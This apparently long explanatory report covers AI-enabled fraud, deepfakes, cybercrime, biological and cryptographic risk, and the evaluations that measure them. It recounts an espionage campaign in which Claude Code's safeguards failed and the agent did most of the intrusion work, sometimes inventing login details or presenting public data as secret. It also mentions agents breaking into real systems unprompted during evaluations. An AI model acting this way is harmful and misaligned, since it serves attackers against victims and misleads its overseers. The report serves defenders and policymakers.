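Software can look for traces that people miss, but it tends to do worse outside the laboratory. When Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues tested freely available detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024, the detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than on older test sets.

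Even a good detector's warnings can be mostly false when fakes are rare. Suppose one phone call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and a detector catches 95% of those calls and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. In a million calls, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes and raise 9,999 false alarms. About 99% of its warnings would be wrong, and people would soon ignore them. The same detector would be much more useful to a bank that ran it only on calls asking for a large transfer to a new account.

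Developers can label a file with a record of its origin, or watermark it by building a faint signal into the image or sound for software to detect later. These methods help honest publishers and can help platforms sort uploads. But labels often disappear as files move between services, and watermarks can fail. Criminals can also choose models that add neither, so a missing label does not show that a picture is real. Labeling a nude image as fake also does not restore the privacy of the person it depicts.

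Payment checks work whether or not anyone notices the AI. A bank can compare the recipient's name with the account, delay an unusual transfer or phone the customer. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most victims tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a reason to stop the payment. The rule does not cover cryptocurrency or card payments, and coins bought on a dating app look like any other small purchase. Some victims also ignore warnings because the fraudster has told them to expect them.

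Investigators can sometimes reach scam victims before they lose all their money. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* describes an FBI programme that has contacted more than 8,000 people in the middle of cryptocurrency investment scams. The programme has reduced losses by more than $500 million, or about $60,000 a person.

Authorities can also intervene in the supply of phone numbers and advertising. In October 2025 police arrested a group of Latvians who rented out 40,000 SIM cards, which customers had used to open more than 49 million online accounts. Europol expects such networks to rebuild for as long as people can legally buy and activate SIM cards in bulk. It also points out that banks can lose their licences for facilitating financial crime, while large technology platforms face no comparable penalty over fraudulent advertisements. EU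 law does, however, allow fines of up to 6% of a platform's worldwide turnover.

To limit AI-generated sexual images of children, developers can remove abuse material from their training data. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,200 suspected items of such material in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train popular image generators. Filtering prevents images of victims' abuse from being reused in training, and may make a model worse at producing abuse images. It does not affect models that people have already downloaded, and Europol reports that offenders often work offline.

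### Laws on sexual imagery

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers realistic AI fakes as well as real photographs. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a child. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

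The Act does not punish someone who makes a faked image of an adult and keeps it private. A victim also has to find the image before asking for its removal, by which time others may have saved it. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the deadline leaves little time to check a complaint, so platforms may delete lawful material to be safe. That risk is real, because the Act protects platforms that remove too much in good faith and has no procedure for restoring a post. But a slower process would give images more time to spread, and an image can go round a school in an afternoon.

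Banning wholly synthetic sexual images of children raises a separate constitutional problem in the United States. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on "virtual" child pornography, partly because making it harmed no real child. Prosecutors can still use obscenity law or show that an image depicts an identifiable child.

The law in England and Wales is broader. Making a realistic "pseudo-photograph" of child abuse has been a crime since the 1990s, whether or not a real child appears in it. It has been an offence to share a faked intimate image of an adult without their consent since January 2024, and to create one or ask someone else to since February 2026, even if nobody shares it. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for possessing or supplying an AI system designed to produce child abuse imagery.

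Strict laws can hinder safety testing, because a developer who checks whether a model will produce child abuse imagery could commit an offence if it does. Vigilance Security Magazine reports that the UK government has announced measures to let designated AI companies and child-safety organisations examine models for this purpose.

Enforcement depends on cooperation between countries. In one case that Europol supported, a 28-year-old ran a subscription service for AI-generated abuse material with customers in 29 countries. Danish police arrested the suspect in 2024. By the end of 2025, investigators from 19 countries had identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests.

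## Computer crime and the growing role of agents

Someone who wants to break into a computer network can use an AI system as an adviser or as an operator. An adviser answers questions and writes code, but a human still types the commands, reads the results and decides what to try next. An operator is an agent that does these steps itself and occasionally reports to the human who chose the target. Without an operator, a group can attempt only as many break-ins as its skilled members have time for, even if AI advice makes them more productive. An operator eases that limit because it keeps working when nobody is at the keyboard.

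### From adviser to operator

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Humans chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude, and Claude's safeguards failed to prevent the misuse. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80–90% of the work, with humans stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign.

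If the estimate refers to labour, humans did between a fifth and a tenth of the work, and the same staff could run five to ten times as many campaigns. If it refers to individual actions, it is weaker evidence of labour saved, because most of those actions may have been quick and routine. Claude also made mistakes that a human had to catch, sometimes inventing login details or presenting public information as a secret it had uncovered. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

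In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the case as semi-autonomous and knew of no report of an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. In tests, AI systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors without help. Up to that point, AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger.

AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, while humans set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. This approach had stood out in November 2025 and had since spread to every class of actor the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One reason is that anyone can now download software that turns a model into an attacking agent.

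This does not strictly contradict the February judgement, because humans still began and ended the operations. Whether such an attack counts as "end-to-end" depends on whether choosing the victim is part of the attack. Anthropic's cases are not typical, so "most" does not apply to cybercrime in general.

Accidents such as the Medicare breach show that agents can break into real systems without human direction. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of the similar incidents during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents suggest that humans stay involved in criminal operations partly because they care whom they rob or spy on.

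### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a broader study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised what each had done, and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations across all 14 of the catalogue's broad categories.

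Most users wanted help with preparation. About 69% had Claude help develop attack software or other resources, 65% used it to disguise files or code, about 56% to gather data from a compromised machine, and 55% to weaken a victim's defences. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Four-fifths of the accounts misused Claude Code, so most of these people had an agent but used it mainly for programming.

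Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the user's threat profile, Claude's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. With addition, someone who built working malware but had no known victim would still score above zero. The score measures how worrying a case is rather than how likely the attack is to succeed.

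The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. But users also asked for different kinds of help. Requests to develop attack resources became 12% less common, while requests to find user accounts on a system, which imply that the intruder is already inside, became 8.9% more common. The median account used 16 techniques in both periods, so the typical user was not trying more of them.

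Technical skill was a poor predictor of which users were the most worrying. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in risk. The number of techniques was an equally poor predictor. The espionage group from November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the agent move from one stage to the next by itself, which ATT&CK has no entry for.

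Anthropic's September report also concludes that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable clue to who is responsible. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated campaign against many victims as a sign of a state or a well-funded gang, because such campaigns took many specialists. Anthropic found that a lone political activist and a state espionage operator could now both sustain one. A government that still relies on sophistication to identify attackers could blame another state for a criminal's work.

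The weak correlation may partly reflect how accounts were selected, though. The study included an account only if Anthropic had caught it and could describe what it did. Unskilled users who failed probably left less to describe. If the study missed many of them, skill would appear to matter less than it does.

### Evidence from outside the AI companies

AI coding tools log what their users type. Researchers at Talos, the threat research arm of the technology company Cisco, collected such logs from offenders' computers. Biasini (2026) reports in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* that a user's existing skill largely determined how much AI helped. Novices could produce malicious software that worked, but it did little and they struggled to improve it. Experts used the same kind of tools to build sophisticated programs.

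The two teams measured different things, which may explain why this seems to contradict Anthropic's finding. Anthropic scored how worrying an account was, while Talos looked at how good the results were. A novice and an expert who ask for the same thing may receive similar scores, though only the expert gets it to work well. The Talos sample is also biased toward careless users, because it came from people who left their logs where researchers could find them.

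*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of data from online criminal communities, is more sceptical and calls the reality "prosaic". It found some early use of AI in large, low-profit schemes such as simple click fraud, where software imitates people clicking on advertisements. It did not find AI widely lowering the skill needed for technical crime, because beginners already relied on ready-made scripts. "Vibe coding", in which a user describes a program and AI writes it, became common among criminals in 2026, but only those who were already skilled used it effectively.

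AI therefore adds little marginal risk when a beginner could already download a working program. The study suggests that AI's largest effect on cybercrime may be indirect, if layoffs and a weak job market push skilled developers into fraud and hacking. Its evidence is weaker on espionage services, which have little reason to discuss their work on criminal forums. It also dates from early 2026, before the latest reports from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

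On 3 November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were finding many more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws. Three weeks later the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that organisations in several sectors had described incidents in which attackers used agent software originally made for authorised security testing.

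A rise in AI-assisted attacks does not necessarily mean a rise in total attacks, because criminals may be using agents for attacks they would otherwise have carried out themselves. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than humans, but they were also "noisy", or easy to detect. The agency warned that later software may be stealthier.

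Neither the agency nor the sceptics found that AI had given ordinary criminals new powers. But an old method can do much more damage when it takes less effort. Within minutes, an agent can find a password that an organisation left exposed and that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

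### Tests on simulated networks

Case reports describe what attackers have done with the models they had, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what newer models can do, usually on systems built for testing. Some of its tasks require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of each task by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

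In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold a year. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. They completed almost all of the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, so the test could no longer measure them well.

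These estimates are rough. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what the newest models can do.

A full attack requires many actions in sequence, so AISI also tests models on simulated networks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a corporate network and an industrial control system. Each generation did better than the last. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model used also brought a similar gain, and the researchers saw no plateau. In later tests, a version of Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the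 industrial one in three of ten.

Those networks were small and weakly defended. AISI then worked with the NCSC on harder ones. The hardest has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

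GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20, so these results do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds.

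AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. If agents are as noisy as the NCSC found, an alert team could interrupt an attack that takes five hours.

Results on real products are less uniform. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

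### Whether AI favours attackers

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders. Chismon's first reason, as Martin reports it, is that attackers get clearer feedback. Software can usually detect whether an attack worked, so an agent can fail, adjust and try again by itself. Defenders often have no such signal. A quiet week could mean that the defences are good, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder is inside undetected.

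Attackers also risk less from mistakes than defenders do. A failed attack may do the attacker almost no harm, but defenders work on the live systems they are trying to protect, so a bad repair or an overly strict rule can cause the outage they hoped to prevent. Chismon concludes that a human must weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Attackers don't have this constraint, so they can automate more of their work and will gain speed that defenders cannot match.

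Anthropic adds that detection now sets attackers back less. When security products began to recognise an attacker's software, the attacker used to lose time and money building a replacement, but agents can now do much of that work.

The reply is that defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before anyone attacks. Chismon's premises are much weaker at this stage, because the defender's agent gets feedback as clear as the attacker's on whether a suspected flaw is real, and engineers can try a repair on a copy of the system. Defenders can also read source code that many attackers can't see, and a single repair by a software maker can protect every customer who installs it.

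Defenders have begun using AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faults in a test version of the institute's research platform, and AISI reports that they found and fixed several real ones. Horne said that large technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Anthropic cites the value of AI to defenders to justify releasing models that criminals can misuse, and its investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the 2025 espionage campaign. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the repairs support it.

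Whether an attacker succeeds depends partly on how quickly defenders fix flaws. Suppose an attacker would take 300 days on average to find and exploit a flaw, with the same chance of success each day, and the defender needs 30 days to fix it. The chance that the attacker gets there first is 1 − e^(−30/300), or about 10%. If AI cuts the attacker's average to 30 days and the defender is no faster, the chance rises to 63%. If AI also cuts the repair time to three days, the chance falls back to 10%. In this simple model only the ratio of the two times matters, so AI helps whichever side it speeds up by the larger factor.

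Once a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. Installation may have to wait for a night when the system can safely go offline. Chismon's argument applies to this last step, even if AI makes the earlier ones much faster. He recommends that organisations begin with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat intelligence for human analysts. The NCSC is also building a system of agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, though Chismon says that making such agents safe enough to act on their own is still an unsolved problem.

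Developers can also give defenders a head start by restricting access to a powerful model at first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. But attackers may soon have a comparable model, since AISI found that open-weight models had narrowed a gap of six to 10 months. Defenders also need more reliable tools than criminals, who can try again when a tool fails. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI security tools lack standard quality checks, which makes them hard to adopt in sectors where reliability is essential.

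The defenders' reply is weakest for neglected systems. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit old weaknesses. If nobody ever repairs the flaw in the example above, an attacker will eventually break in, and AI shortens the average wait from 300 days to 30. The NCSC says that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it has seen, but good practice takes staff and money. A large cloud company can use AI to fix its own code and send out the updates within days. A small hospital with an old scanner that its maker no longer updates has no fix to install, and may have to keep the machine off the network or replace it.

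## Which scientific abilities cause the most concern

The frontier models that find flaws in software also help people with chemistry, biology and mathematics. Most of this help is harmless, such as explaining to a student why an experiment failed. How worrying a scientific ability is depends mainly on how many people its misuse could harm, whether the harm would spread by itself, whether defences exist, how scarce the skill is today, and whether a developer can withhold the ability without also blocking beneficial work.

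Scarcity of skill matters because AI adds little where the skill is already common, or where people lack materials rather than skill. Restricting an ability also does less harm when it can be separated from legitimate work. Hardly any civilian needs to know how to design a nuclear warhead, so a developer loses little by training a model to refuse such questions. But virologists ask every day how viruses infect cells, and a model that refuses to answer them slows work on vaccines.

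### Why most attention goes to biology

Chemical weapons can kill many people, but the number depends on how much of the substance reaches them, and the harm does not keep spreading from one victim to the next. Doctors have antidotes to some nerve agents, and nearly every country has joined a treaty that bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections. The skill needed to make chemical weapons also seems less scarce than the skill needed to make biological ones. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, killed people with sarin after its biological weapons had failed.

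Chemists cannot easily separate harmful from beneficial work, because designing safe drugs requires predicting which molecules are toxic. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported reversing the aim of a drug-discovery system so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. They showed how easily someone can redirect such a system, but because they made none of the molecules, they did not show that the designs would work or that an attacker could produce them.

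Nuclear weapons are far more destructive. A single bomb killed around 100,000 people in Hiroshima, and no medicine protects against the blast. But a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only states have managed to produce, in large facilities that are hard to hide. Producing this material is the hard step in the five-step project described earlier, and a chatbot's advice on physics barely helps with it. Weapon design is also fairly easy to separate from civilian work, and US law has treated it as secret since 1946.

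A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The material is easier to find than the material for a nuclear weapon, because hospitals and industry use it, but the harm is much smaller. In 1987, scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Four people died, about 250 were contaminated, and more than 100,000 sought screening out of fear.

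Biology is different mainly because some pathogens spread by themselves. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid each other, and they die out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. But a small release of a pathogen can still cause a large disaster, which a small release of poison generally can't.

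Biological defences exist but are slow. The first authorised Covid-19 vaccine to complete large trials arrived about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was a record. By then about 1.5 million people had died, according to official counts.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for putting biology first: this ability to spread, and the fact that laboratory equipment and synthetic genetic material have become cheaper and easier to obtain. If materials are less of an obstacle, protection depends more on would-be attackers lacking know-how, which a language model can supply. Anthropic found in July 2025 that every safety framework published by a frontier AI developer mentioned biological risk.

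There are good reasons for doubt. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still consider equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures serious obstacles for novices. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that studies were at an early stage and often speculative or limited in method, though trials have since added evidence. Anthropic describes an AI-assisted biological attack as unlikely but potentially very harmful, and its staff disagree about the size of the risk. A contagious weapon could infect the attacker's own side, which makes it useless for most political and military aims.

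Biology therefore gets priority more because of the possible scale of harm than because of evidence that an attack is likely. This priority also means that developers test chemical abilities less, so finding few alarming results in chemistry is only weak evidence that those abilities are safe.

### Testing abilities instead of listing pathogens

Biology is too broad a subject for a safety test, since most biological research poses little risk to the public. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators assess what a model lets its user do, instead of which dangerous pathogens it can discuss.

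Governments have often regulated biology through lists of named pathogens. Lists are clear because anyone can check a name against them, and Pannu and colleagues would keep them for controlling access to physical organisms, for instance at export. But a list cannot include an organism that nobody has made yet, and officials may feel reassured by it when they should be watching for new abilities. An approach based on abilities can cover unfamiliar organisms, but it requires more judgement because experts may disagree about whether a model meaningfully helps with a task.

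Pannu and colleagues matched AI abilities to the two categories in the US government's 2024 policy on risky research. Category 1 covers dual-use research of concern, such as work that could make a pathogen more transmissible. Category 2 covers work that could give a pathogen the potential to cause a pandemic, or increase that potential. Pannu and colleagues would test first for abilities that could help someone create a transmissible threat to people, or a similar threat to animals, plants or the environment. They would test later for abilities related to non-transmissible pathogens and toxins, because their harm is self-limited.

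This order differs from the one used in ordinary laboratory safety, which gives more attention to common, smaller accidents. The order makes sense if evaluators have time to test only a few abilities. But a "self-limited" harm can still kill a great many people, so the order is a poor reason to skip the later tests altogether.

By May 2025, researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of the abilities that Pannu and colleagues listed as examples. No independent group had yet published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. In 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for the policy behind the two categories, but Hanke, Rath and colleagues noted in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) that it had still not appeared.

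### General models and design tools

In biology, a general model such as Claude or ChatGPT is mainly useful for explaining and troubleshooting, and unlike a textbook, it can answer a novice's follow-up questions. Bengio and colleagues report that such models can give tailored advice by video and audio during an experiment and supply some of the practical knowledge that people usually learn in a laboratory.

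Biological design tools can propose molecules that do not exist in nature. Bengio and colleagues describe a model that generated a significantly modified virus, the first time AI had designed a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people. AI-generated designs often fail, so someone still has to make and test them. But a tool that quickly produces many candidates can save a skilled team a lot of time.

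The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, distinguishes between lowering barriers to entry and raising the ceiling of harm. A model lowers barriers if it lets more people use methods that experts already have. It raises the ceiling if it helps experts do something nobody could do before. People mostly worry that general models will lower barriers and that design tools will raise the ceiling.

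Many design tools are freely available. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about one in seven of the leading tools was both high-risk and open. However, the study counted accessibility as part of misuse potential, so the two measures partly overlap.

Few developers of biological AI models add safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which 3% of 375 tools had any, and Hanke and colleagues cite a later one of more than 1,100 models in which fewer than 1.5% did. Most biological models pose no substantial risk and need no safeguards, so these percentages make the problem look worse than it is. The share of high-risk models with working safeguards would be a more useful figure, but Hanke and colleagues found that nobody outside the development teams normally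 tests the safeguards.

Hanke and colleagues propose reviewing the riskiest biological models before anyone trains them. A model would need review if its developer could reasonably expect it to have an ability of concern, or planned to train it on sensitive data. Reviewers would weigh the risks against the benefits and recommend proportionate precautions. A university or funder could require this review before work begins, much as some already do for laboratory experiments.

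The proposal to review models before training suits narrow design tools better than general models, because developers of narrow tools usually know what they are trying to build, while dangerous abilities can emerge in general models without anyone intending them. Broad biological models fall in between. Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that such reviews involve subjective judgements, but the reviews happen while the developer can still change the plan.

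### Agents that use the tools

Many design tools are difficult to use because the user may have to choose the right one, prepare the data, write code and interpret the output. An agent built on a general model can do parts of this work, so someone who could not operate a specialised tool may be able to ask for its results in ordinary language. The Frontier Model Forum cites a test from June 2026 in which agents completed the first steps of choosing and operating several biological tools.

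Agents can also control physical equipment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes agentic systems that work entirely on a computer from "self-driving laboratories", which choose experiments, carry them out with robots and use the results to choose the next ones. In the 2000s, before today's chatbots, King's robot scientist Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in physical experiments. Its successor, Eve, searched for drugs.

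A self-driving laboratory is limited to a defined area of work, so a robot set up to screen drugs cannot simply switch to any other biological task. Cloud laboratories, where customers pay to run experiments remotely, could give an agent a wider choice of equipment. King warns that AI scientists could connect reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. The same connection could make medical research faster and easier to reproduce.

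The Forum points out that general models and biological tools may have abilities in combination that are not apparent when each is tested separately. It wants evaluators to test them together, but testing every combination is unrealistic. Ten general models and 1,100 biological models make 11,000 pairs, not counting combinations that include a third tool or a robot. Evaluators will have to choose, and the tools already rated as high-risk are an obvious place to begin.

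Agents are also harder to monitor than chatbots, because the warning signs may be scattered across files, code and requests to several tools, each of them ordinary by itself. Experiments the Forum cites suggest that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough when an agent uses them.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. So many systems rely on the same few algorithms that breaking them could affect almost everyone with a phone or bank account, though it would not injure anyone directly. Very few people have had the skill to do this, but once an attack is published, anyone can copy it.

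In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to make public and when. They did not name the algorithms, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

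The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The NSA, the US agency for code-breaking and electronic intelligence, had reached a similar judgement with two other agencies three days earlier. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

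The "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers, already offer a defence because they use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Whitehouse said they already protect about 70% of UK internet traffic. But replacing the remaining older systems takes years, and Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their switch in the first half of 2027. New cryptography also cannot protect messages that a spy agency has already copied and may decrypt later.

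Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so there was much less reason for secrecy.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Christopher Soghoian, a specialist in privacy and security, argues that the lack of information in December encourages panic and a rushed, expensive upgrade, and that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. His argument is more convincing for disclosing the names of the algorithms than for disclosing the methods of attack. Organisations need the names to decide which systems to replace first, but they can replace them without knowing how the attack works. However, attackers would learn where to look from the names alone,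 and they already know from the announcement that there is something to find.

Soghoian also relays a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had halted the companies' AI cryptography research. According to that report, the agency proposed requiring security clearances for any further work and getting a "first look" at findings. Soghoian thinks a halt would be unwise and ineffective. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise argue that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others could too.

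Both companies are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such misuse is hard to distinguish from honest work, because cryptographers trust an algorithm only after many skilled people have tried and failed to break it.

### How experts rank the dangers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

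"Dangerous capabilities" tied with two other risks for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was 21.0%, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to 12%.

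The "dangerous capabilities" in these figures include weapons development, but also deception, persuasion, hacking and an AI system's ability to copy itself, so the figures do not estimate the danger from biology or any other single science. The financial threshold also means that an attack on banks could count as a catastrophe without killing anyone.

The experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe was, while their typical estimates of expected harm clustered around the middle of the scale. This disagreement was greater for dangerous capabilities than for risks such as cybercrime, where past cases provide some guidance. Their priorities also differed. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose their three greatest concerns, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities.

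Saeri and colleagues caution that the participants were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%. But at least one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths instead of one million, so we can't tell from the gap which group judges the risk better.

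## What trials in biology have found

The argument that AI brings biological weapons within reach of more people requires four premises to be true: AI models can supply expert knowledge, a lack of that knowledge is what stops most people who would want such a weapon, untrained people can act on what a model tells them, and they can get the materials and equipment. Researchers have tested models' knowledge thoroughly, but they have run only a handful of trials on whether novices can use it, and almost none on whether novices could obtain the materials.

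### Expert knowledge

SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that writes biology tests for AI models, examined early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before the model's release. SecureBio gave it four question-and-answer tests, including one with 322 questions on practical virology and troubleshooting experiments. The model scored 52% on that test, higher than every expert who had taken it. It also beat all the experts on two of the other tests, and on the fourth it beat all but one, who had answered only two questions.

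The test is so hard that the model could outscore every expert with 52%, even though it got nearly half the questions wrong. The experts averaged about 22%, and an answer counts as correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones.

Agents can also do some biological work on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three tasks that require both biology and programming, and every agent outperformed the median expert. In three laboratory runs, a robot followed instructions written by an OpenAI model and produced the intended result. Agents are less reliable with specialised biological software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, found that many models named the right tool for a given function about 80% of the time. They did worse when the question described a realistic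 project, and most could not operate the tools consistently.

Agents also struggle to decide which experiment to run next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave agents the evidence available at the time, and compared the agents' choices with the laboratories'. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. This score may be a little harsh, because the laboratory's choice was not necessarily the only good one. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they had failed to apply. Someone who knows enough biology to give such hints may therefore get much more from an agent than a novice can.

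### The hands-on skill objection

Many sceptics argue that missing information is not the main obstacle, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. This is know-how that people learn through practice and struggle to put into words, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued from the history of state and terrorist programmes that lacking this know-how, and the organisation needed to share it, held them back more than lacking written information. Aum Shinrikyo's failure fits her argument, since the cult had money and science graduates.

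In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Aidan Peppin and colleagues argued that researchers need to examine every step from obtaining information to causing harm. They concluded that the available studies did not show an immediate risk from the models of 2024.

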